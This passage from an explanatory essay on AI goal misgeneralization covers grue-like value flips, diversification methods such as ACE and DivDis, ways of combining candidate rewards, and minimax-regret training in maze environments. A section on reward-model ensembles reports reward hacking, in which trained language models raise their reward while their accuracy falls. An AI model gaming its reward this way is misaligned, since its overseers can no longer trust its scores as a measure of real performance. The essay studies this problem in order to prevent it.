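Simplicity has the same weakness, because what counts as simple depends on the language used. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) accepts this, but adds that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, meaning that people should prefer "green" because they have used it in far more predictions than "grue".

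### Does ignoring flips need a notion of relevance?

Armstrong replied to Filan that a system should ignore "grue and bleen" flips unless there is evidence for them. If the person will want a low balance later, there should be signs of this now, such as a plan to cash out on a certain date.

This is sensible advice, but the evidence alone cannot justify it, because the person's behavior fits both goals equally well until the chain reaches the critical length. A system also cannot ignore every new feature that made no difference in the past. In Filan's contrasting case, everyone's consciousness has been switched off. The old data contain no evidence about that change either, and a system that ignored it might go on treating smiling, unconscious bodies as happy people. Armstrong said a system can ignore a flip if nothing that "seems relevant" has changed, which leaves open how the system would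 know what is relevant.

Filan asked how anyone would write this in code. Armstrong suggested that odd candidates would cancel out, since for every one that reverses a value, another doubles it. This works only if the candidates pair off in the right way. If the value has always been X, "drops to zero" and "doubles" average to X, but, as Filan pointed out, "stays the same" and "reverses" average to zero. Treating the odd candidates as evenly spread around X assumes that X is the normal continuation.

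Armstrong then named two sources for a prior, which is the weight each candidate gets before the evidence is considered. One is complexity, including whether the rest of a person's values contain such flips, which they don't. He did not want to rely on it too much. The other is people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. If asked whether they would like their values to reverse when the blockchain gets longer, most people would say no.

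Asking about meta-preferences adds information because the question concerns a case that has not happened yet. But the system still has to interpret the answers, which also fit the hypothesis "people mean this until the chain reaches that length." Armstrong's reply therefore needs a prior notion of relevance. He compared the problem to ordinary induction, where people manage well enough with the priors they have. A trained network also needs a suitable prior.

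### Diversification can produce grue

Ordinary training probably protects a network against most such flips, because the labels don't reward learning a switch that makes no difference in the source data. Diversification weakens this protection by rewarding a second model for disagreeing with the first.

Suppose one head has learned to classify HappyFaces images by expression. The other head could follow the same rule on images that resemble the labelled set and reverse it on images that resemble the unlabelled set, a shortcut that Pagliardini and colleagues warned about with D-BAT. This rule has the same form as grue, with "in the labelled set" in place of "before t". ACE's target loss would still fall to zero as the two heads became certain, provided both answers were common enough, because ACE sets a minimum amount of disagreement but no maximum. DivDis penalizes a complete reversal, but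 it would not penalize a head that reversed its answers on half of the unlabelled images, chosen without regard to expression, because the two heads' answers would then be independent.

Daniels and colleagues count disagreement over unrelated features as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. One remedy they suggest is to penalize differences between the network's internal representations of source and target data, which would make it harder for a head to tell the two sets apart. This could help if the sets differ in lighting, but it might also hide the conflicts that matter, because cows on sand are also a difference between the sets.

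### Do networks share human concepts?

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people's sense of similarity evolved because it helped their ancestors survive, but neural networks have no such history. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses features that networks use to make predictions but that people cannot understand. These features also make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause mistakes. A network could therefore predict well using features that people would not consider relevant.

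ACE prefers decision boundaries in regions with few examples. This helps only if human concepts have their boundaries there too, as Daniels and colleagues assume. They base this assumption on the natural abstractions hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that a small amount of information about most physical systems is enough to predict their effects far away, that human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

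A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* accepted that useful abstractions exist but doubted that they are unique, because people with nearly identical brains use different concepts across cultures and academic fields. Some ancient cultures, for example, had no concept of zero. Another commenter found the hypothesis more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", a concept that may depend on accidents of human evolution.

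Wentworth replied that people on a tropical island may never use the concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so no second concept lies arbitrarily close to "snow", and a few examples are enough to show which concept somebody means. If he is right, "green until t" should not be a serious competitor to "green". The top digit and the bottom digit could still both be natural abstractions, so somebody would have to choose between them.

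Diversification can work with this weaker claim because it only requires the intended concept to be somewhere in a manageable set. The commenter who doubted uniqueness also hoped this would be true.

The experimental evidence comes mostly from comparing networks with each other. Daniels and colleagues cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that increasingly capable networks converge on a common internal representation of the world. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that size alone can make networks look more alike. Wide layers raise some similarity scores even between unrelated representations, and deep networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which makes a good match by chance more likely.

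To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of inputs and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Inputs still had many of the same nearest neighbors in different networks, even when one network handled images and the other text, but the distances between inputs did not match. Chance has little effect on the neighbor measure. If each of 1,001 inputs has 10 neighbors, unrelated networks share about 10/1,000, or 1%, of them, regardless of the networks' size.

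Later work disputes how far the agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that networks also agree on larger-scale relations among inputs, but much less on exact distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correction itself can remove the overall convergence when applied to the best match across layers, so the question remains open.

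Shared neighborhoods help ACE, because images that one network groups together will tend to be close together in another. But the gaps between groups also depend on distances, and the evidence that networks agree on distances is weaker. The networks also learned largely from pictures and text that people made, which could explain some of the agreement without natural abstractions. Agreement that arose this way would still help in practice. The commenter who doubted uniqueness expected a system trained on captioned pictures to pick up the concepts in the captions.

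Similar representations apparently do not guarantee similar decisions, either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models' representations using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.875 in the layers before the decision and 0.274 in the layers after it. Size can inflate such scores, but it would presumably inflate both.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved that one agent's concepts can be translated into another's under certain conditions, even if those conditions hold only approximately. The result does not establish whether "human happiness" meets them.

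### Three features, two heads

Armstrong told Filan that having the right goal among the candidates is a bigger challenge than choosing it. He thinks most of the problem is already solved if a system is unsure whether its goal is happy people or videos of happy people.

Two heads may not be enough to capture the intended goal. Suppose each stacked-digit training image also has a colored frame, blue around zeros and red around ones, and the label really refers to the frame. One head learns the top digit and the other learns the bottom digit. If all eight combinations of top digit, bottom digit and frame color are equally common in new images, each head will be right about half of them.

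| Feature that differs from the other two | Share of images | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | Agree and are right |
| Top digit | 25% | Disagree; the bottom-digit head is right |
| Bottom digit | 25% | Disagree; the top-digit head is right |
| Frame | 25% | Agree and are wrong |

On a quarter of the images, both heads make the same mistake and nothing alerts the operator. Asking a person about one disagreement doesn't reveal the problem, because one of the heads will always match the answer. The head selected this way is right on only half of all images. Asking about 16 disagreements, as Lee and colleagues usually did, would probably reveal the problem, since each head would match only about eight answers. The operator would learn that neither head follows the intended rule, but would still have to train one that does.

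Adding heads lets a system consider more candidate goals, but it quickly increases the number of ways the heads can disagree. F heads can disagree in 2ᶠ − 2 ways, which is 2 for two heads, 6 for three and 62 for six. Daniels and colleagues wrote ACE's loss for any number of heads, but they used two in every experiment and proved their results only for two. With their batches of 64 unlabelled images and a bound of 0.5, ACE divides 32 images equally among groups, one for each kind of disagreement. With three heads, each group would get five images. With six, each would get none, because 32/62 rounds down to zero. The version of the loss that combines the groups avoids the rounding, but it could take all 32 images from one or two kinds of disagreement and never separate the remaining heads.

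## Acting and asking when candidate goals disagree

A system must often act before it has identified the intended goal, even if that goal is among its candidates. It can average the candidate rewards, choose the action with the best worst-case score, vary its behavior to satisfy each candidate some of the time, or ask a person.

### Three routes past a laptop

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a table, and its training fits two reward functions equally well. One rewards fast delivery and the other rewards keeping the coffee away from a laptop. The robot can take three routes, with these invented scores:

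| Route | Speed reward | Laptop reward | Average | Lower score | Sum of logarithms | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the laptop | 12 | 1 | 6.5 | 1 | 2.48 | 4 |
| Small detour | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.30 | 3 |
| Wide detour | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 7 |

Averaging favors the straight route, while the worst-case rule favors the wide detour, which scores 5 whichever reward is right. Adding logarithms favors the small detour. A logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, so a very low score under one candidate lowers the total more than a very high score under the other raises it. The small detour also has the smallest possible maximum loss, where loss is how far a route scores below the best route for the same reward.

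Varying the route makes sense if the robot can try twice and only the better attempt counts. If it picks the route for each attempt independently, its best policy is to go straight 60% of the time, make the small detour 7% of the time and make the wide detour 33% of the time. The better attempt then scores 7.23 on average, compared with 6.5 for always going straight. But for a single delivery, the same mixture averages only 5.97.

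If the robot asks first, it scores 12 or 5 depending on the answer, or 8.5 on average. That is 2 points more than it scores by acting on the average, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than 2 points.

These comparisons assume that a point of speed reward is worth the same as a point of laptop reward, which the training data may not establish. Multiplying every laptop score by 10 would not change how that reward ranks the routes, but averaging would select the wide detour and the worst-case rule would select the straight route. Adding logarithms would still select the small detour, but that rule has a different weakness, because adding 10 points to each original laptop score would make it select the straight route. Aligned AI's prudent CoinRun agent, which pursued both candidate rewards, had an easier task because each reward only had to separate success from everything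 else.

### Diminishing returns and opposite signs

On AXRP, Armstrong argued for combining candidate goals conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms. He pointed out that human preferences usually have diminishing returns. People disagree about how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, and many have no answer at all, but few of the possible answers lead to a world without art or people. A system can still find many outcomes that are good by most accounts without settling the exact trade-off.

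The logarithm keeps a system from ignoring the less likely goal. Suppose a system has confidence w that the first of two goals is right, and gives that goal a share x of its resources and the other goal the rest. If it maximizes the plain average, wx + (1 − w)(1 − x), it gives everything to the more likely goal. If it maximizes w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x), the best share is x = w. A goal with a 10% chance of being right then gets 10% of the resources instead of nothing.

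Armstrong said that even a goal of making paperclips would combine easily with a goal of human flourishing, because the system could produce more of both.

Filan's counterexample again used the bank balance. Once the blockchain reaches the critical length, the two candidate rewards have opposite signs, so no action is good under both. If R₂ = −R₁, the two rewards average to zero for every action. The worst-case score is −|R₁|, so the worst-case rule picks the action with rewards closest to zero. The sum of logarithms is undefined when the rewards are nonzero, because one of them is negative.

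Armstrong replied that conservative combination was "more a placeholder than a full method" and conceded that it does not really work for "strictly antagonistic" values. His example was a utility function that values extreme suffering, which is very hard to combine with one that values happiness. He expected most cases to involve trade-offs instead of exact opposites.

That may be true of human values, but diversification can create artificial opposites, as when D-BAT's second model reverses every answer of its first. A system that trains its candidates this way would need to remove such reversals before combining the rest, or a meaningless candidate could cancel out the intended goal.

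### Spreading behavior over the candidates

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, tested spreading on exactly opposed rewards. Their method samples n actions and a reward function R, and trains the policy to maximize the average of

max[R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ)],

where Y₁ to Yₙ are the sampled actions. The policy therefore does well if at least one of its actions satisfies each plausible reward.

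In one experiment, a small language model read three integers and wrote five more. One reward was +1 if all five had the same parity as the prompt's last integer, −1 if none did, and 0 for a mixture. The other reward was the negative of the first. With ordinary training on the average of the two rewards, the model learned nothing because they canceled out. With the new method, it produced both kinds of answer, so a single attempt satisfied a given reward about half the time, and repeated attempts nearly always included one that did.

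This is useful if a person can pick from several drafts. But about half the time, an agent that acts only once would do the opposite of what its designers want.

Spreading is also a poor rule for single actions when one candidate is more likely than the other. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the best policy for candidates that each have a different correct action. With two candidates and two sampled actions, this policy follows each candidate as often as it is likely to be right. If one has a 75% chance, the policy follows it 75% of the time, so a single action is correct with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. Always following the likelier candidate would be correct 75% of the time.

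Their larger test trained a language model with 2 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a panel of eight judges. Each judge rewarded answers that matched its own target, but only six, three or one of the eight had the correct target. Spreading held up better than ordinary training on the average reward and better than two cautious rules for combining reward models that Coste, Anwar and others proposed in 2024. One rule uses the lowest reward, and the other uses the average reward minus the standard deviation.

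The formulas help explain why the cautious rules did badly here. An answer can satisfy all eight judges only if they all have the same target, so the lowest reward is usually zero even for a correct answer. If a share p of the judges accept an answer, the other rule gives it p − √(p(1 − p)), which is positive only when more than half of them accept it. With three correct judges out of eight, a correct answer that the other five reject scores about −0.11, while an answer that every judge rejects scores 0. Cautious rules like these work only when most of the candidates are roughly right. Diversification doesn't guarantee this, because it may produce one good candidate and several bad ones.

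### Limiting the worst possible loss

When several reward functions fit the available feedback, the reward is only partially identifiable. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of these functions the feasible set. Most existing methods pick one function from the set and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the output x that minimizes

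max L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set,

where L(r, x) is the loss from using x if r is the true reward. When x is a policy, this is the rule that chose the small detour in the coffee example.

A simulated three-lane road illustrates the approach. A person, Alice, values passing a ball, a square and a triangle at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The system had only six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39.

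The rewards that fit this feedback put the difference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The method made the robust choice, the midpoint of 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64, twice as much. The midpoint still could not establish which way of driving Alice prefers, because the range includes both positive and negative values.

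Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback when the worst-case loss is too large. Their method picks an action and also calculates how bad that choice could be, so it can help a system decide whether to ask. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set. Diversification produces only a few candidates, a much smaller set, so the largest loss among them may greatly understate the real risk.

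### Do the candidates share a mistake?

Language model developers have used groups of reward models since well before the recent work on spreading. They hope an answer that exploits a flaw in one reward model will score badly with the others.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles made reward hacking less severe but did not eliminate it. Ensembles did better when their members came from different pretraining runs (the long initial stage of training on text) than when they differed only in the random seed for the final stage. Some flaws remained even in the more varied ensembles because every member made similar errors.

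Later work has mostly reinforced this conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an average of n reward models approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n if their errors average out. If the models share a bias, adding more of them leads to the policy that is best for the biased reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgments of several evaluators first improved at school mathematics problems. With longer training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, much as happened with a single evaluator.

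Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much shared errors reduce the benefit of additional judges. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, they are worth as much as

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent judges. In one test, four judges were worth only about 1.5. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.56, and at this correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8. The estimate is rough because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, whose own noise can look like an error that all four share.

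They also proved that comparing the judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge adds a point to long answers. The scores would be the same if the judges were accurate and long answers really were a point better. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as an answer key or a person who knows the subject.

In another experiment, five judges helped choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Choosing by their average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Using five judges instead of one improved the result by 2.8 percentage points on average. No weighting scheme clearly did better than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was small, and only 3% of its answers were correct, so the benefit could differ for stronger models.

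Diversification should reduce shared errors because it trains candidates to differ, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble differ mostly by chance. But diversified candidates can still share a mistake, and neither averaging nor a worst-case rule will correct it. The two heads that both ignored the colored frame are an example.

### Asking about the goal

Armstrong described asking a person as a "practical stopgap" that works with current systems but would fail with more capable ones. He suggested that a system might eventually extrapolate from human feedback, or act conservatively without feedback. For now, asking often takes little effort, and a good question can do more than select from a fixed list of candidate goals.

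*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a system that identifies what its training demonstrations left unclear. When people show a robot how to carry a cup, they may keep it upright every time but move it past a laptop at widely varying distances. The distance may not matter to them, or they may just have been concentrating on the cup. The system measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares that with simulations in which the demonstrator either controls or ignores the feature. It then names the unclear feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

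The researchers first tested this on a simulated robot arm. Simulated people gave 10 initial demonstrations and up to five targeted ones. The system generally learned the intended reward faster than when it asked about random features, though the advantage varied between features. In a harder version, half of the eight features were irrelevant, and a language model decided which ones to consider. Its decisions provided the notion of relevance that Filan had asked Armstrong to specify.

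Twelve people then taught a real robot under three conditions. In these, the robot either asked for more demonstrations without explanation, showed its current behavior before asking, or named the feature it was unsure about. Each person gave three demonstrations per task. When the robot named the feature, each demonstration took about 17 seconds, or about 50 seconds per task.

Naming the feature raised the normalized reward by 0.021 on average, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. But the system had given extra weight to the named feature when learning from the new demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing what each demonstration was meant to teach.

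The study did not test whether the robot could find the right question, because the researchers always had it name the correct feature. The explanations also did not make the work feel significantly easier. Five participants preferred the explanations, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

A person's instruction can also help distinguish between rewards that fit the same demonstration. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify which parts of the robot's surroundings matter, given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". Training then penalizes the reward function if its output changes when the irrelevant parts change. If the person says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest route to work out what the robot should avoid.

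This method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data. It requires an instruction with each demonstration, but a short sentence can rule out many candidate goals at once. By contrast, a person's choice between two behaviors provides at most one bit of information, and Hwang and colleagues note that learning a reward from such choices often takes thousands of comparisons.

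### Asking for help anywhere unfamiliar

Asking for help whenever a situation seems unfamiliar could protect an agent even if the intended goal is missing from its candidates. The helper supplies an action, so the agent can continue without first retraining on a new reward.

When Trinh and colleagues tested this approach on CoinRun, the "mentor" was their expert agent, not a person. They measured the burden of asking for help as the share of time steps on which the first agent asked, and tested each method on 1,000 levels.

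In one set of methods, the agent asked for help when it seemed unsure of its next action, such as when the probability of its preferred action was lower than on 80% of training steps. Five such uncertainty measures all improved performance, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely asked when it encountered the coin in an unusual place.

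The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, which looks for observations unlike those in training. It did better than the measures of uncertainty, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the screen. But asking at random did about as well as the detector and significantly better than those measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because they came throughout the level, including before the agent had missed the coin.

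In later tests on CoinRun and the cheese maze, a simple rule of asking after a long time without success outperformed sophisticated detectors. The rule suits a game where the agent can turn back, but when mistakes are irreversible, the agent might ask too late.

Candidate rewards could give the agent a better reason to ask, because "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" call for different actions when the coin is in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues did not test this. The agent would also have to predict the conflict before it reached the coin or ran past it, since the two reward functions score only arrival at the coin or the wall.

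The two approaches differ greatly in how much human help they would need. If a person replaced the mentor and the agent asked on 5% of steps, a 200-step level would require 10 answers, and 50,000 levels would require 500,000, because the agent in this experiment did not learn from the help it received. Aligned AI's ACE agent played the same number of test levels after a person answered one question about its goal. A mistake in that answer would have affected every later level, whereas a bad answer from a mentor directly affects only one step.

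## The cheese maze: training on levels that expose a proxy goal

Diversification is useful when nobody can supply rewards in the new situations. In other cases, designers have a correct reward function and a simulator that can produce almost any situation, but the situations that would expose a proxy goal rarely occur in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed searching for those situations automatically, using an adversary that picks the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score.

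The main example is a version of the maze in which a mouse learns to run to a corner because the cheese is usually there. If the mouse ignores cheese elsewhere, the adversary picks more mazes with cheese elsewhere, until running to the corner is no longer a good strategy. No one has to program the adversary to target the corner.

### Regret and distinguishing levels

Let V(π, θ) be the average return of policy π on level θ under the intended reward R. The policy's regret on that level is

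G(π, θ) = max V(π', θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π'. A mouse that scores 0.3 on a maze where it could have scored 1 has a regret of 0.7. If walls cut the cheese off completely, every policy scores 0 and has no regret.

On a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy reward R' scores more than a fixed margin C below the best possible score under R. Other policies that are optimal for R' may still score well under R. For example, if walls block the way to the corner, no policy can reach it, so every policy is optimal for R', including one that fetches the cheese.

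Training and deployment use the same set of possible levels in different proportions. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to 0 and does the most damage when β is close to 1.

### One level in 10,000

Real training rarely finds the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that it stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π with

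V(π, train) ≥ V*(train) − ε and V(π, deploy) < V*(deploy) − βC,

where V* is the best possible average return. This policy is also optimal for the proxy R' in deployment.

Suppose that 1 training level in 10,000 is distinguishing and that training stops once the average return is within 0.001 of the best possible. A policy that pursues only the proxy might score 1 on every ordinary level and 0 on every distinguishing one. Its average in training would be 0.9999, which is high enough for training to stop. It would still be high enough if distinguishing levels were ten times as common. If 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the policy's average there would be 0.05.

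The theorem shows that training could accept such a policy, but not how likely training is to produce one.

### Letting an adversary choose

The alternative is to judge each policy by its regret on the mixture of levels that is worst for it. The minimax regret policy makes this worst case as small as possible:

minimize over π: max G(π, Λ) over all mixtures of levels Λ.

The second theorem is that any policy within ε of this minimum satisfies

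V(π, deploy) ≥ V*(deploy) − ε,

whatever mixture of levels it meets in deployment. The proof is short. A policy that can see the whole level can act optimally on each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the one in deployment.

In the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, so the proxy-follower's regret would be 1, a thousand times the permitted 0.001, no matter how rare those levels were in the original training data. If the adversary can only get within η of the worst mixture, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. The proof does not use R', so it covers proxies nobody has thought of.

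The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see everything. Suppose that on some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse can open only one. Its best option is to choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.5. A mouse that also has a regret of 0.4 on other levels, because it ignores visible cheese, still follows a minimax regret policy, since its worst regret is still 0.5. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how, once the agent reaches this limit, the adversary samples only levels where regret cannot fall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect that a refinement like the one in that paper would restore the guarantee.

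Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a simpler adversary that picks the levels with the lowest scores. In the cheese maze, it mostly chose unsolvable levels. These made up about 80% of its collection for most training mixtures, whereas about 18% of ordinary levels are unsolvable. The agents learned so little that they did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. An adversary that picks levels by regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has a regret of zero.

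However, regret does not distinguish missed benefits from harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* criticizes comparisons with the best possible outcome for this reason, and proposes comparing an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. A mouse that never moves has high regret but leaves everything as it was. An adversary that maximizes regret gives this failure the same priority as active damage with equal regret.

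### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds based on the mazes Langosco and colleagues used to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. The last column of the table shows roughly what share of training levels had to distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one before ordinary training produced the intended behavior.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
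|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Ordinary training here means domain randomization, which draws new levels from a fixed mixture. The two regret-based methods come from unsupervised environment design, which chooses training levels automatically as the agent learns. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced the regret-based approach, and later researchers promoted it mainly as a way to make agents more capable.

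One of the regret-based methods, prioritized level replay, stores 4,096 levels and trains the agent only on these. It keeps sampling new levels and retains the ones with the highest estimated regret. The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall or the mouse. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL had to find a distinguishing level by sampling before it could produce variations of it.

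The researchers estimated regret in two ways. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average score on a level from its best score so far on that level. The other estimate uses the highest possible score instead, which a program can calculate for these small mazes but usually not for realistic tasks.

Both methods generally did better than ordinary training when distinguishing levels were rare. In the corner maze, every regret-based version learned to find the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the true best score worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. At that rate, ordinary training in the cheese mazes would draw only about 16 distinguishing levels out of roughly 1.6 million.

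The failures of ordinary training were real cases of goal misgeneralization. The agents still did well on ordinary levels, and on levels that separated the proxy from the intended goal, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried too many keys.

Longer ordinary training helped a little. In the dish maze with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since more training should reduce ε. When distinguishing levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million. Regret-based runs took about twice as long per training step because they also had to test levels, but the ordinary runs had 7.5 times as many steps, so extra computing does not explain the difference.

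The dish maze also showed how the agent's input affects the goal it learns. The researchers made the dish easy to notice by encoding its position six times and the cheese's position only once. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust. Extra copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to produce a dish-seeking mouse but had little effect on the regret-based methods. An adversary can apparently compensate for a bias toward the proxy even when nobody knows about the bias.

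### Where regret-based training still failed

The second theorem assumes an adversary that can find the worst levels. The practical versions found them less often as distinguishing levels became rarer, and all eventually misgeneralized except ACCEL with the true best score. That version also failed when the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, because it had none to multiply. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere solved this problem. Its designers had to make the cheese's position adjustable but did not have to know that the position mattered.

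A more serious weakness appeared in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the reason is that an agent rarely gets a high score by luck when there are only three chests. If it always collects the keys first, its best score on a level is about as low as its average, so the estimated regret is close to zero even when the agent could have opened the chests much faster. The adversary is then unlikely to choose the levels that would expose this habit, and ACCEL's greater freedom to choose levels seems to have made the problem worse.

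The 2020 method estimated regret by training a second agent on the same levels and subtracting the first agent's average score from the second's best. That would help if the second agent learned the intended goal, but if both agents run to the corner, the estimate is again close to zero.

Researchers working outside the study of goal misgeneralization have also found problems with regret estimates. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, in *No Regrets*, found that the usual approximations do not correlate with regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that larger environments make the problem worse. Their new estimate did better, but they did not design it specifically to detect proxy goals.

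*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) favors levels that the agent solves some of the time, instead of estimating regret. Using that method here would be risky, because a mouse that never reached cheese outside the corner, even by accident, would get little practice on the levels it most needs.

The researchers tested one trained agent from each setup on 122 copies of a maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with better methods found the cheese in more positions, but some that found it almost everywhere still failed at a few isolated spots. A good average score on distinguishing levels can hide such failures.

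### Minimax regret or ACE?

Before the agent acts unsupervised, minimax regret and ACE both need access to situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. For an agent, both also involve further training in those situations. They differ mainly in where the reward comes from.

| | Minimax regret | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in distinguishing situations | Must already be correct | Not needed; ACE learns candidate rewards |
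| Source of these situations | A simulator that can generate them | Unlabelled examples, with a lower bound on how common they are |
| Human input | A reward function that covers every level | One answer in the CoinRun experiment |
| Main technical risk | The adversary misses levels or misjudges regret | No candidate matches the intended goal |

Training with minimax regret can enforce a choice of goal that somebody has already made, but it does not infer what the designers want. Although the dish maze is based on the ambiguous gem-and-line maze, its reward function settles the choice by giving 1 for the cheese and nothing for the dish.

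A mistake in the reward could make the adversary harmful. Suppose a programming error gives a reward for touching a certain wall in 1 level out of 10,000. The error would have little effect on ordinary training. But a regret-maximizing adversary would look for those levels, because an agent that ignores the wall misses the reward, and training on them would teach the agent to touch it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such rare cases. They also argue that more capable AI systems should make better adversaries, but a better adversary would also find errors in the reward faster.

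ACE does not rely on a reward in the new situations, but it has nothing like the adversary for finding rare ones. The 50 new levels in the *CoinRun* experiment came from a set in which the coin's position was always random. If they had come from a mixture with 1 distinguishing level in 10,000, the chance of including any would have been about 0.5%. In the image and text experiments, Daniels and colleagues tested ACE only at mix rates of 10% or more. In the mazes, ordinary training with a correct reward already worked at 10%. The first percentage is a share of unlabelled examples and the second is a share of rewarded levels, so they are not directly comparable, but ACE remains untested in the range where the adversary was most useful.

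Minimax regret therefore suits games and simulated robots whose success a program can check. CoinRun is one example, because the game can detect when the agent touches the coin. ACE suits tasks where examples are plentiful but feedback is scarce, such as recognizing emotions in photographs, or where people can judge individual cases but cannot write a general rule. Neither method can work if no situation that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy is available before deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest asking for help as one alternative.

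### Searching for levels where candidate rewards conflict

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as underspecified on rare distinguishing levels, and encourage safe behavior despite the uncertainty. They do not describe such a method, but ACE's candidate rewards could take the place of the single trusted reward. Suppose π₀ is the best policy for candidate R₀, and π₁ is the best policy for R₁. An adversary could then look for levels with a high value of

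max[G₁(π₀, θ), G₀(π₁, θ)],

where G₀ and G₁ are regret under the two candidates. These are levels on which pursuing the wrong candidate would be most costly. A person could look at one of them and choose a reward, and the agent could then train on many such levels using that reward. The search would also supply ACE with more conflicting examples, which are the ones it needs to improve its candidates.

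If nobody is available to answer, the agent could minimize its largest regret across all levels and both candidates. This extends the rule that Lazzati and Metelli use for uncertain rewards. But on a level where the agent can satisfy only one candidate, its best option may be to choose at random, with a regret of 0.5 under each. As in the problem of the two doors, the agent could then lose up to 0.5 on all other levels without increasing its worst regret. An answer from a person removes one candidate and this source of unavoidable regret.

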